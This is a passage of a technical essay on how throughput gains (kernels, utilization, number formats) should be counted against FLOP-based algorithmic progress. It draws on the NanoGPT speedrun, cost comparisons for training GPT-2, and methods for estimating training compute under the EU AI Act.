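Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, studied the price of running models, not training them. They estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the technical part of this fall, they used only models with freely available weights, which many companies can host, so competition keeps profit margins low. Then they divided the rate by the fall in hardware prices. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this reduced the rate from 4.6× to 3.2× a year.

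They attribute the remaining 3× or so to algorithmic progress, which they define both as a reduction in the operations a task needs and as all technical progress outside hardware. Faster kernels fit only the second, broader definition. The calculation doesn't remove their effect, so the 3× probably includes better serving software and at least some of the gain from smaller number formats.

Energy measures also include throughput gains, unless the chip's power use rises in proportion to its speed. It didn't when Patel and Nishball switched H100s from BF16 to FP8. *The Price of Progress* cites a study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues that found a 3.1-fold improvement in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025, after controlling for hardware. That is about 1.8× per year.

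Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, define efficiency gains in FLOP, so they give FlashAttention a gain of 1× despite its practical speed-up of 2–4×. In their own tests on small GPT-2 models, FlashAttention cut training from 106 to 83 minutes and from 484 to 320 minutes, but the FLOP-based gain was 1.06× for the smaller model and 1.00× for the larger. FlashAttention performs the same calculation as ordinary attention, so the 6% gain is presumably noise.

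Elsewhere, Sanderson and colleagues treat time saved as if it were FLOP saved. They estimate a gain of about 7× for one form of sparse attention, which compares only some pairs of tokens, based on speed-ups of 9× in its forward pass and 6× in its backward pass. Sparse attention does reduce FLOP, but part of those speed-ups may come from the kernel, and attention is only part of a training step.

They also estimate DeepSeek-V3's gain over Llama 3.1 405B at about 11×, based on 2.79 million GPU-hours versus 30.84 million. Using GPU-hours instead of FLOP makes little difference here, because DeepSeek reported an MFU of 39% and Meta 41%, on chips with the same BF16 peak. The ratio in FLOP would be about 11.7×. If one run had reached an MFU of only 20%, using GPU-hours would have changed the estimate by a factor of two.

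*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) instead catalogs 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pretraining. The list includes improvements in hardware utilization, such as FlashAttention, lower precision and ZeRO, which divides a model's training state among chips. Nine of the 36 needed negligible FLOP to develop. Barnett explains that researchers can check a mathematically equivalent implementation without training a whole model, although they may need many chips to test it.

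Barnett gives no annual rate of progress for the catalog. His figure of 2.53× a year is the growth in the FLOP that researchers use for experiments. He also quotes a roughly threefold annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability, but that rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, so it leaves out the utilization improvements in the catalog.

| Work | What it measures | Headline rate | Where a throughput gain goes |
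|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | FLOP to match AlexNet | 44× in seven years, about 1.7× a year | outside the measure |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | FLOP to reach a given prediction error | about 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×) | compute |
| Gundlach and colleagues, on training | FLOP in experiments, extrapolated to larger budgets | about 2.1× a year | outside the measure |
| Ho and colleagues | FLOP to reach a given capability score | about 6× a year (1× to 50×) | compute |
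| Epoch AI's overview | best guess for all training compute | about 10× a year (2× to 50×) | compute |
| DAWNBench, in Hernandez and Brown | dollars to match ResNet-50 | 184× in under a year | included |
| Gundlach and colleagues, on prices | price of running models, adjusted for hardware prices | about 3× a year | algorithmic progress |
| Sanderson and colleagues | mostly FLOP, sometimes GPU-hours or speed-ups | no annual rate | depends on the innovation |
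| Barnett | innovations used in two families of models | no annual rate of progress | included in the catalog |

Subtracting one of these rates from another doesn't give the throughput gain, because they cover different years and tasks, and some concern running models instead of training them. The rates are also very uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) finds that the compute needed to reach a target accuracy halves every 7.7 months for a target of 60%, but every 0.67 months for a target of 88%. Epoch AI's overview of research on language models finds error bars from 1.1× to 300× a year.

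### One gain in two sets of accounts

For a fixed kind of chip, effective compute breaks down into five terms:

**effective compute = chips × time × peak × MFU × algorithmic efficiency**

Multiplying the first four gives training FLOP, so a FLOP-based account groups MFU with compute. A cost-based account groups it with efficiency, because the lab pays for chips and time whether or not the chips are busy. Both accounts give the same product if MFU appears in only one place.

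Suppose a lab trains on 1,000 H100s for 100 days in BF16, at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. Better software raises MFU from 34% to 54%, the rise Patel and Nishball measured in 2024. The lab can then train a larger model on the same budget or the original model for less.

| | Before | After, same budget | After, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFU | 34% | 54% | 54% |
| Chip-hours | 2.4 million | 2.4 million | 1.5 million |
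| Training FLOP | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Total cost | $4.8 million | $4.8 million | $3.0 million |
| Cost per 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.65 million | $1.04 million | $1.04 million |
| FLOP needed for a given capability | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

With the budget fixed, training FLOP rises 1.59×. In a FLOP-based account, the lab has used more compute and made no algorithmic progress, whereas in a cost-based account it has spent the same amount and paid 37% less per FLOP.

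If the lab trains the original model instead, it still saves $1.8 million and finishes 37 days sooner. The FLOP-based account shows no change, because the model, its FLOP count and its benchmark scores are the same as before.

### Counting the gain twice or not at all

Suppose the lab also finds an algorithm that halves the FLOP needed for a given capability. With the same chips and training time, its effective compute rises by a factor of 1.59 × 2 = 3.18. The table shows two correct ways to calculate this figure and two incorrect ones.

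| Calculation | Growth in resources | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP and FLOP efficiency | 1.59× | 2× | 3.18× |
| Chip-time and cost efficiency | 1× | 3.18× | 3.18× |
| FLOP and cost efficiency | 1.59× | 3.18× | 5.04× |
| Chip-time and FLOP efficiency | 1× | 2× | 2× |

Multiplying FLOP by cost efficiency counts the throughput gain twice, because the extra FLOP already include it, and makes the result 59% too high. Published numbers are easy to combine in this way. For example, Gundlach and colleagues quote growth of 4.1× a year in the training FLOP of notable models. Multiplying that by the 3× from *The Price of Progress* would mix a FLOP total with a price-based efficiency rate, and training with inference.

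The opposite mistake is to track chip purchases, assume constant utilization and multiply by a FLOP-based rate of algorithmic progress. In the example, this omits the throughput gain and gives a result 37% too low. The error is largest when a lab keeps the same chips while its software improves, or when it moves from BF16 to FP8 and the analyst keeps using BF16 figures.

Constant utilization is a better assumption across several generations of chips, because developers' reported MFU has barely risen. A forecast based on future chips' peak performance and a constant MFU may therefore be about right, but only if engineers keep making up for the efficiency lost on new hardware. The forecast would be too high for a lab that couldn't get well-tuned software for its new chips.

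### Architectures that depend on fast kernels

Even consistent accounting can credit an architecture with gains that partly come from a kernel. Sanderson and colleagues point out that the success of mixtures of experts in modern language models also depended on techniques for spreading the experts efficiently across many chips. A FLOP-based study attributes the whole saving in operations to the architecture, no matter how slowly the architecture runs.

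NVIDIA's GB300 benchmarks give an idea of how much this can matter. With the November 2025 software, the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3 ran at 1,088 TFLOP/s per chip and the dense model Llama 3.1 405B at about 2,430, counting 6 FLOP per parameter per token. By June 2026 the figures were 1,648 and about 2,550, so DeepSeek-V3 had gone from 45% of the dense model's speed to 65%.

Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate from earlier research that a mixture of experts needs half as many FLOP as a dense model to get the same result. If the mixture of experts performed FLOP at 45% of the dense model's rate, training would take 12% longer. At 65%, which the newer software makes possible, training would take 23% less time. The architecture's FLOP-based gain is 2× in both cases.

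This example is an illustration, not an assessment of DeepSeek-V3. The factor of two wasn't measured on these models, and Sanderson and colleagues put the gain from mixtures of experts at 7–11×. With a saving that large, the architecture would have been worthwhile on the older software too. But the example shows why testing each architecture only with today's best kernels can exaggerate what it would have achieved when researchers invented it.

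Software can also make an architecture look worse than it is. If engineers have spent years tuning kernels for transformers, a lab that compares training times may reject a new design only because its code hasn't been optimized. Counting FLOP avoids this problem. But some architectures are inherently easier for chips to run. A transformer processes all the tokens in a training text at once, while an LSTM has to process them in order, which leaves more of the chip idle. Part of the transformer's practical advantage is therefore higher throughput, which isn't included in the 352× gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate from FLOP.

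To separate the contributions, researchers would need to measure the training time needed to reach a given loss for all four combinations of old or new architecture and old or new kernels. If neither change helps much without the other, any split of the credit is again a convention.

### More operations in less time

Recomputation can shorten training even though it adds operations. An H100 can do roughly 590 FLOP in the time it takes to read one number from memory, so recalculating a number with fewer FLOP than that can be faster than storing it and reading it back.

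Attention scores, for example, can be faster to recalculate than to read from memory. Each score compares two lists of numbers, commonly 128 long, which takes 256 FLOP. For a text of 8,192 tokens, the full matrix of scores in one attention head has 67 million entries. Reading them from memory takes about 40 microseconds. Recalculating them takes about 17 microseconds at the chip's peak speed, or 35 at half that speed. FlashAttention recalculates the scores in the backward pass instead of loading a stored matrix.

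The chip performs more operations but finishes sooner. Training therefore looks less efficient when measured by total operations, unchanged when measured by only the operations the model requires, and more efficient when measured by time.

Recomputation doesn't always save time, and Korthikanti and colleagues sped up training partly by doing less of it. Whether extra operations save time depends on how long they take and what memory traffic they replace, so the total number of operations isn't enough to tell.

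### Should throughput count as algorithmic progress?

The best reason to keep throughput separate is that it behaves like additional hardware. Making a lab's chips run 1.59 times as fast has the same effect as giving it 1.59 times as many chips, except that a larger cluster needs extra communication. Algorithmic gains can depend on scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9× at one level of performance and 29× at a better one. Combining both kinds of gain in one annual rate hides that dependence.

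Throughput also has a ceiling on a given chip and number format, while nobody knows of a comparable limit on how much algorithms can reduce the FLOP needed for a capability. Extrapolating a measured rate that includes a burst of kernel tuning will therefore overstate future progress. And engineers have to rewrite their fastest kernels for new generations of chips, while algorithms such as the transformer carry over.

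The argument for including throughput is that labs are limited by money, chips and time rather than by FLOP. Hernandez and Brown themselves say that institutions generally care about dollars in the end. A measure that ignores speed can also count unhelpful changes as progress, such as one that cut ResNet-50's FLOP count but slowed the network in Bartoldson and colleagues' tests.

There is also precedent for counting these gains. Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark that ran successive versions of commercial programs for mixed-integer optimization, a type of planning problem, on fixed hardware. The programs' speed on 1,892 problems doubled about every 13 months over 21 years. Because the benchmark measured search time, it counted improvements from better code as well as better mathematics. Its designer ran a company that sold such a program, so he had an incentive to find rapid progress,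 but timing the software on fixed hardware was a reasonable way to measure what customers gained.

For most purposes it's better to record the two gains separately, because they can't be recovered from the combined gain alone. An analyst can multiply them when the question is about cost. Separating them works particularly well for kernels that leave the calculation unchanged.

Lower precision is harder to separate because it affects both compute and algorithmic efficiency. For example, a 4-bit format might train 1.5 times as fast but need 13% more tokens to reach the same loss. In a FLOP-based account, algorithmic efficiency falls by about 12%, and the 1.5× speed-up appears only as more compute. A measure of algorithmic progress alone would therefore include the extra tokens but not the speed-up, even though the lab reaches the same loss in less time.

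## How large are these gains beside savings in computation?

The most detailed public data for comparing throughput gains with FLOP savings come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. Training in the contest has become roughly 30 times faster since 2024, almost entirely because it needs fewer FLOP. Other changes contributed only about 1.1×. Throughput gains were larger for training runs that began with less optimized software, and in one case they may have exceeded the FLOP savings.

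### The NanoGPT speedrun

Entrants must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. They can change the architecture, the optimizer, the batch size and the code, but not the stream of training tokens. The starting point in May 2024 was llm.c, Andrej Karpathy's code for reproducing OpenAI's 2019 language model, GPT-2. That code took 45 minutes to train the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records since then, which cut the time to 1.43 minutes.

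Hans Gundlach, whose work with colleagues on algorithmic progress appears above, split this speed-up into two factors:

**speed-up = FLOP saving × gain from everything else**

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) used the AI tools Claude and Codex to estimate the training tokens and FLOP of each record. FLOP fell nearly as fast as training time, which left a factor of about 1.1× for everything else. If the total speedup is 30×, the FLOP saving is about 27×. He also had Claude assign each record to one category, such as architecture or optimizer, and architecture was the largest. He calls this sorting subjective because many records combine several changes.

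The 1.1× comes from dividing one much larger number by another, so it is sensitive to errors in the AI tools' estimates. If the estimated FLOP saving is 20% too high, the remaining factor would be 1.3×, which would still be small beside the FLOP saving.

The contest's records give a similar result without AI estimates. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's page from February 2025, lists both time and tokens.

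| | llm.c, May 2024 | Record in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 45 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Training tokens | 10 billion | 0.73 billion |
| Tokens per second per chip | 463,000 | 507,000 |

Training time fell 15-fold and the number of training tokens fell 13.7-fold, so throughput rose by only about 10%. The arithmetic per token also changed somewhat, so this isn't exactly Gundlach's measure.

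The starting code left less room for throughput gains than most. Gundlach points out that llm.c already used FlashAttention, merged kernels and PyTorch's compiler. Its 463,000 tokens per second per chip equals 344 TFLOP/s at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or an MFU of 35%. That is about what Patel and Nishball got from NVIDIA's software on a much larger model in January 2024.

### Gains that cancel out

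The 10% is a net figure. Three of the first 21 records mainly made the same training steps run faster.

| Record | Change | Time before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Overhead of the Muon optimizer divided among the chips | 15.2 to 13.1 minutes | 16% |
| 7 | Newer version of PyTorch | 13.1 to 12.0 minutes | 9% |
| 10 | Activations stored in BF16 | 8.2 to 7.8 minutes | 5% |

Together, these records made training 1.33 times as fast. But the first mostly recovered time lost to the Muon optimizer. Contestants had introduced Muon three records earlier because it helps the model learn more from each token, but its extra calculations slowed every step. Without the first record, the gain is 15%, and other token-saving changes probably used up the rest of the difference.

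Some records combine both kinds of gain. Record 12 cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes by switching to FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature that produces fast kernels for unusual attention patterns, and using it on much longer stretches of text. Measured in FLOPs, the saving comes from the new attention pattern, but that pattern probably wouldn't have saved time without a kernel that could skip the unused parts of the attention matrix.

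The rules also exclude some throughput gains. After record 21, the organisers banned a compiler setting that saved about 3 seconds (1.7%) per run, because it added about 25 minutes of compilation before the clock started. A frontier lab would accept that delay for the same percentage saving on a run lasting months.

Throughput seems to have mattered more in later records. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how the record fell from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds in 2025. In its rough breakdown, engineering saved about 9 seconds and changes in the machine learning saved about 19, so engineering supplied about a third of the itemized saving.

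Gundlach calls non-FLOP improvements relatively minor. He reports that earlier, initial work by Parker Whitfill suggested they were substantial, though still smaller than FLOP savings. Gundlach doesn't quote a figure from Whitfill, so it isn't clear how far apart the two estimates are or whether they start from the same baseline.

### What eight chips can't show

The original llm.c run took about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Nemotron 3 Ultra took almost a million times as many. The speedrun's eight chips are in one machine, and the model fits easily on each of them, so contestants have no reason to work on pipeline bubbles, slow machines or traffic between thousands of chips. The speedrun therefore leaves out most of the gains from hiding communication, which were four times as large as the gains from better kernels in ByteDance's breakdown of its own system.

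Small models also use small kernels, which are harder to run near peak throughput. Contestants may have left MFU near 35% because cutting FLOP was easier. On the contest's second track, with a model of about 350 million parameters, Gundlach found a larger gap between the fall in FLOP and the fall in time. That comparison doesn't start from llm.c, though, because the first record lacks the necessary data.

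FLOP savings may not carry over fully to larger models either. The contest's organisers scaled up the October 2024 code to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, for $233. Karpathy's baseline cost $576, or 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the same code was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as llm.c, although the two comparisons use different measures of quality. The organisers expect some of the contest's tricks not to scale.

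For some large runs, a ratio of training times on a fixed task understates the value of the software. Gundlach argues that techniques such as FlashAttention and better parallelism matter mainly because they make larger models feasible. With long texts, ordinary attention needs so much memory that utilization would fall to almost nothing. Without the faster kernel, a lab would choose a shorter text length or a smaller model rather than train the same model more slowly.

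### What it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019 and 2024

To look for larger gains before 2024, Gundlach compared the cost of training GPT-2 XL, the version with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019 and in Karpathy's replication five years later. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware and fewer FLOP, he treated what remained as better utilization:

**residual = (old cost ÷ new cost) ÷ hardware gain ÷ FLOP saving**

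The cost of the original training run is uncertain. Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes, puts it at about $43,000, based on 32 TPU v3 devices running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. Gundlach uses $50,000, the top of his range, which is 74 times the $672 cost of the replication. He estimates that the replication needed a third as many FLOP, because it trained on about 30 billion tokens of better text instead of 100 billion.

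For the hardware gain, he divides each chip's peak by its hourly price. A TPU v3 device had a peak of 420 TFLOP/s and cost $8, and an H100 cost $3.44. With an H100 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s, each dollar buys 11 times as much arithmetic. The residual is then 74 ÷ 11 ÷ 3, or about 2.25×. (His text rounds the hardware gain to 10, which would give 2.5×.)

But 1,979 TFLOP/s is the H100's peak for FP8, or for BF16 with sparsity, and Karpathy's run probably used neither. Gundlach doesn't state the run's number format, but the speedrun code, which descends from llm.c, first used FP8 in January 2025, and only for the model's last layer. The run's cost is also consistent with dense BF16. At $3.44 an hour, $672 buys 195 chip-hours. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens in that time requires 384 TFLOP/s per chip, which is 39% of the dense BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s and normal for well-tuned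 code.

Using the BF16 peak halves the hardware gain to 5.5× and doubles the residual to about 4.5×. The remaining uncertainty comes from how many passes OpenAI made over its training data in 2019, a figure OpenAI never published. Gundlach assumes 10 passes, while other papers give 12, 20 or 100.

| 2019 cost | H100 peak (TFLOP/s) | Passes over the data | FLOP saving | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
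| $50,000 | 1,979 | 10 | 3× | 2.3× |
| $50,000 | 989 | 10 | 3× | 4.5× |
| $43,000 | 989 | 10 | 3× | 3.9× |
| $43,000 | 989 | 20 | 6× | 1.9× |

Gundlach chose 10 passes partly because 20 would push the residual below 1, which would mean that utilization had got worse. He calls that result nonsensical. With the BF16 peak, 20 passes give a residual of about 2×, so that reason for preferring 10 no longer holds.

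The correction also changes which factor is larger. Excluding hardware gains, the cost fell 12- to 14-fold, and the split between throughput and FLOP savings depends on the number of passes. Throughput contributed about 4× and FLOP savings about 3× if there were 10 passes, but about 2× and 6× if there were 20. Assuming 10 passes also implies that the 2019 run reached only 11% of its chips' peak, while DeepMind reached 33% on the same kind of chip for Gopher in 2021. This makes a higher number of passes somewhat more likely, though early code could have been that slow.

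Besides software gains, the residual includes changes in cloud companies' profit margins and differences between TPUs and GPUs that their peak speeds don't reflect. Gundlach warns that errors in the prices and passes could make the residual anything from negligible to fairly large.

### Byrnes and his commenters

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, started a related dispute over how much this kind of engineering can contribute. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), he groups kernels, parallelization and lower precision as "optimizations". He suggests that, for a fixed chip and training setup, they might gain 20× over a careless first implementation and about 3× over one that engineers have worked on for some months. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, and both figures are guesses.

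One commenter on an earlier version argued for about 2× instead of 20×, citing reported MFU. It was 30% for Megatron-LM on a single GPU in 2019, 55% for MegaScale in 2024, and 39% for Llama 4 on 32,000 H100s in 2025. These figures differ by less than a factor of two over six years. Byrnes accepted the data but replied that flat MFU does not reflect the work of keeping utilization steady on new chips and larger clusters.

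Another commenter doubted even a 10× gain. This commenter wrote that FlashAttention speeds up attention about threefold, but that most of a transformer consists of large matrix multiplications that were already fairly efficient, so a 10× gain would require a very poor starting point.

The estimates differ mainly because they start from different places and hold different things fixed.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Gain | Basis |
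|---|---|---|---|
| Careless first version to well-tuned code | chip and setup | perhaps 20× | Byrnes's guess |
| Code after some months of work to later code | chip and setup | about 3× | Byrnes's guess |
| GPT-2 XL, 2019 to 2024 | model size and approximate quality | 1.9× to 4.5× | reworked from Gundlach |
| Reported MFU, 2019 to 2025 | nothing | under 2× | commenter's list |
| GPT-3 175B on H100s, January to December 2024, BF16 | chips and model | 1.57× | Patel and Nishball's measurements |
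| NanoGPT speedrun, 2024 to 2026 | chips and target loss | 1.1× | Gundlach's estimate |

Converting the guesses to MFU makes them easier to judge. If well-tuned code reaches 50%, a 20× gain means starting at 2.5%. Some code is that slow, and NVIDIA's tenfold gain for DeepSeek-V3 in JAX shows how far even an early version presumably written with care can lag. But nobody would run a large training job at 2.5%, so the 20× figure is weak evidence of how the cost of such jobs changed over time.

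Byrnes's 3× is more relevant and harder to reach. Patel and Nishball started at 34% in BF16, and three times that would be 102%, so a 3× gain is possible on such a system only if it includes a change of number format. Even going from January's BF16 code to December's FP8 code gained 2.3×.

Karpathy reported that his newer project, nanochat, beat GPT-2's score on a set of tests for about $73, roughly 600 times less than in 2019. Byrnes also splits this full fall in cost, up to 2026, into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimizations and 8× from better data. The 2.5× doesn't support Gundlach's 2.25×, because Byrnes picked four plausible numbers that multiply to 600 and says he didn't check them in detail. His hardware figure is more useful because it comes from a separate trend in price-performance of 30% a year. Dividing the H100's BF16 peak by nanochat's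 price of about $3 per chip-hour gives 6.3× the TPU v3's performance per dollar, close to that trend. Using 1,979 TFLOP/s would give 12.6×.

### The ceiling on throughput

Byrnes's main argument against extrapolating these gains is that they have a ceiling. Utilization can't exceed 100%, and a number can't have fewer than one bit. At 40% MFU, better software can make a given chip at most 2.5 times as fast in the same number format, or 1.85 times if the practical limit is the 74% that Pedersen and colleagues measured.

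If throughput rose 25% a year, a run at 40% would reach the 74% limit in less than three years. Gundlach estimates that FLOP efficiency at GPT-2's scale improved about 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2026. At that rate, FLOP efficiency would improve 3.7× by the time throughput reached its limit, and could keep improving afterwards.

FLOP savings must also have a limit, since no algorithm can learn from nothing, but nobody knows where it is. Gundlach expects progress on the speedrun to stop eventually, as it has in other tightly constrained problems. But he thinks several more orders of magnitude are possible, especially if the rules allow larger changes to the architecture.

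The ceiling helps to test claims about the pace of progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that an earlier estimate of 1.68× a year for algorithmic progress left out efficiency and hardware, and guessed that the current rate was about 4×. Better throughput alone couldn't explain the 2.4× difference for long, because it would have to raise MFU from 40% to 95% in one year.

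Byrnes suspects that Amodei's 4× figure counts some gains twice. In his example, a lab has 60% utilization, buys more chips and drops to 40% because of the extra communication. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. Amodei might count their work as a 1.5× improvement, but multiplying that by the growth in the number of chips gives too large a total, because utilization has only returned to where it started. Byrnes also takes the figure to imply at least 3,000× over seven years, which he finds implausible. A commenter objected that Amodei was estimating the current rate, not the average since 2018.

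### New chips reopen the gap

The ceiling applies to one chip and one format, and labs keep changing both. A new chip usually starts further below its peak than a well-tuned old one, so engineers can again gain speed by tuning. One reason is that the peak applies only to matrix multiplication. According to *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles*, other operations on the A100 can reach at most 19.5 TFLOP/s instead of 312, so they take a larger share of the running time whenever matrix multiplication gets faster.

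The two changes of chip generation examined earlier required software gains of 14% and 59% to restore the old MFU. If three changes in a row each required a gain in that range, the software gains would compound to between 1.5× and 4×, yet MFU would end where it started. Cumulative throughput gains from software can therefore exceed the limit on any single chip.

A forecast based on chips' peak FLOP/s and a constant MFU already includes these gains, so they aren't a separate source of growth on top of hardware.

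Smaller number formats raise the hardware's peak throughput, but they can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 1. Going from BF16 to NVFP4 already took two halvings. If each remaining one doubled the peak, together they would raise it another 4×, but the loss of quality at 4 bits is already large enough to cancel some of the gain.

### The cost of another 1%

If throughput gains were running out on the speedrun, and FLOP savings weren't replacing them, each improvement should take more work than the last. METR tested this in July 2026 by estimating how much human labor each 1% cut in training time required. Two leading contributors said that six of their records had taken about 24 hours each and cut training time by 9.8% in total. An AI model also estimated the hours spent on every record from its code and discussion. METR multiplied these estimates by 1.58 because they were too low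 for the six records METR could compare. Both approaches gave about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

The labor cost of each 1% cut stayed about the same while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. Halving the time again would take 69 successive 1% cuts, which at that rate would cost about $170,000. Up to record 19, each 1% had cost only about $200. METR attributes the lower cost to contestants importing techniques that other researchers had already developed, so the $200 leaves out most of the work.

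Contestants could keep finding improvements of some kind at a steady cost, and most of those improvements saved FLOP. METR didn't separate throughput gains from FLOP savings, so the flat cost doesn't show that throughput gains are holding up. The estimate is rough. It leaves out the contributors' computing costs and research by other people, and one contributor spent around 500 hours over the year thinking about and discussing ideas that he didn't assign to any record. METR itself tries values from $1,000 to $10,000.

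A 1% saving on a $100 million training run is worth $1 million, far more than $2,500. But testing an idea on the speedrun takes minutes, while METR notes that a lab may need millions of dollars of compute to find out whether a change helps a frontier model. This favours work on kernels, which engineers can check without training a whole model, as Barnett pointed out.

METR also gave AI agents up to $10,000 each to improve record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. After repeated checks, Claude Opus 4.8 had improved it by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The contest's maintainer most liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data, which was a pure throughput gain of about 0.4%. Many of the other changes adjusted training schedules, and the maintainer would have rejected some as too closely fitted to the target loss. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents on a version of the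 contest that counts training steps instead of time, so faster kernels can't help. The agents used about 14,000 H200 hours and reached 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

Forecasts of AI speeding up its own development depend partly on whether returns to research stay this steady. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort yields 1.07 doublings of efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. In his model, progress can't keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips unless this number exceeds 1. His main evidence is the rate from *The Price of Progress*, which still includes gains from better serving software. If such temporary gains account for more than about 6 percentage points of the annual improvement, his central estimate falls below 1 once they run out. The interval is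 too wide for removing these gains to settle the question, but knowing their size would help.

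## How much do these gains distort estimates of a model's training compute?

An architecture-based estimate of training compute depends only on the model's active parameters and training tokens, so faster kernels and smaller number formats don't affect it. A hardware-based estimate starts from the number of chips and how long they ran. Anyone who can see only the chips has to guess their peak speed and utilization, which depend on the number format and the software.

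Suppose an outsider knows only that a developer ran 3,000 H100s for 100 days. The utilization figures that Patel and Nishball measured on H100s in 2024 give three different estimates of the training compute.

| Assumed format and software | Peak (TFLOP/s) | MFU | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, January 2024 | 989 | 34% | 8.7 × 10²⁴ |
| BF16, December 2024 | 989 | 54% | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| FP8, December 2024 | 1,979 | 39.5% | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |

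The highest of the three answers is 2.3 times the lowest, and they fall on both sides of 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Pairing one format's utilization with another's peak makes the estimate worse. Using 54% with the FP8 peak gives 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than any of the three.

If the developer disclosed that the model had 100 billion parameters and 14.5 trillion training tokens, the estimate of training compute would be 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP regardless of the software used. The run would take 100 days with the January software, 63 days with December's BF16 code and 43 days in FP8.

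### A check on two open models

Meta and DeepSeek published enough about Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 to calculate both estimates.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | 2.79 million |
| Architecture-based estimate | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Hardware-based, with the developer's MFU (41% and 39%) | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Hardware-based, assuming 30% to 50% of the BF16 peak | 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 to 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
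| Hardware-based, assuming 39.5% of the FP8 peak | 8.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |

With the developers' own MFU, the hardware-based estimates are about 18% higher. Part of the gap is attention, which the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter leaves out. The chip-hours may also include time when the chips weren't training at the reported rate.

The last row is more worrying for DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek did train largely in FP8. An outsider who knew this might reasonably use the FP8 peak and NVIDIA's FP8 utilization, and would overestimate the compute by a factor of 2.4. Wrongly assuming BF16 gives a much better estimate, because DeepSeek's code ran at about 385 TFLOP/s per chip, roughly half of what NVIDIA got from FP8 on a dense model.

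In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on 23 models with enough published detail and found that the estimates typically differed by a factor of about 1.4. They also cite earlier work in which the two estimates differed by at most a factor of two, even when some inputs were guesses.

### Why outsiders start from the chips

Most developers of closed models don't publish parameter or token counts. Chips are harder to hide, because large clusters need buildings and power, and companies mention them in filings and announcements. But the number of chips a company uses is much larger than the number it used on one model. In September 2026, Epoch AI launched an explorer that estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers from power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' figures, but its totals combine research, training and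 inference.

Estimating a single model's training compute from a company's capacity therefore also requires assuming what share of the compute went to that model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, their estimates are 12.3% and 22.6%. An outsider who picked the wrong one of these shares could be off by as much as in the 3,000-chip example, even before assuming a utilization rate.

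### What the Commission asks of developers

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) have an annex on estimating training compute. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers may use either method, or another one, if in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

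A developer that reports 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is within the margin if the true figure is between 0.77 and 1.43 × 10²⁵. That range includes both BF16 answers in the example. No single reported figure could cover all three answers, because it would have to be at most about 1.2 × 10²⁵ to allow for the lowest and at least about 1.6 × 10²⁵ to allow for the highest. But a developer knows which format and software it used, so the 2.3× range reflects outsiders' uncertainty and doesn't mean that developers can't meet the margin.

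The annex excludes activations that the software recomputes to save memory, so the right utilization figure is MFU, not HFU. The difference between them can use up most of the margin. A developer who used HFU for a run with full recomputation, like that of Korthikanti and colleagues, would overstate training compute by about a third, and the true figure would be 25% below the reported one.

The annex's hardware formula doesn't specify this and refers only to the "average percentage of GPU utilisation". That wording is risky because common monitoring tools use "GPU utilization" to mean the share of time a chip is running any kernel, which can be close to 100% while MFU is 20%.

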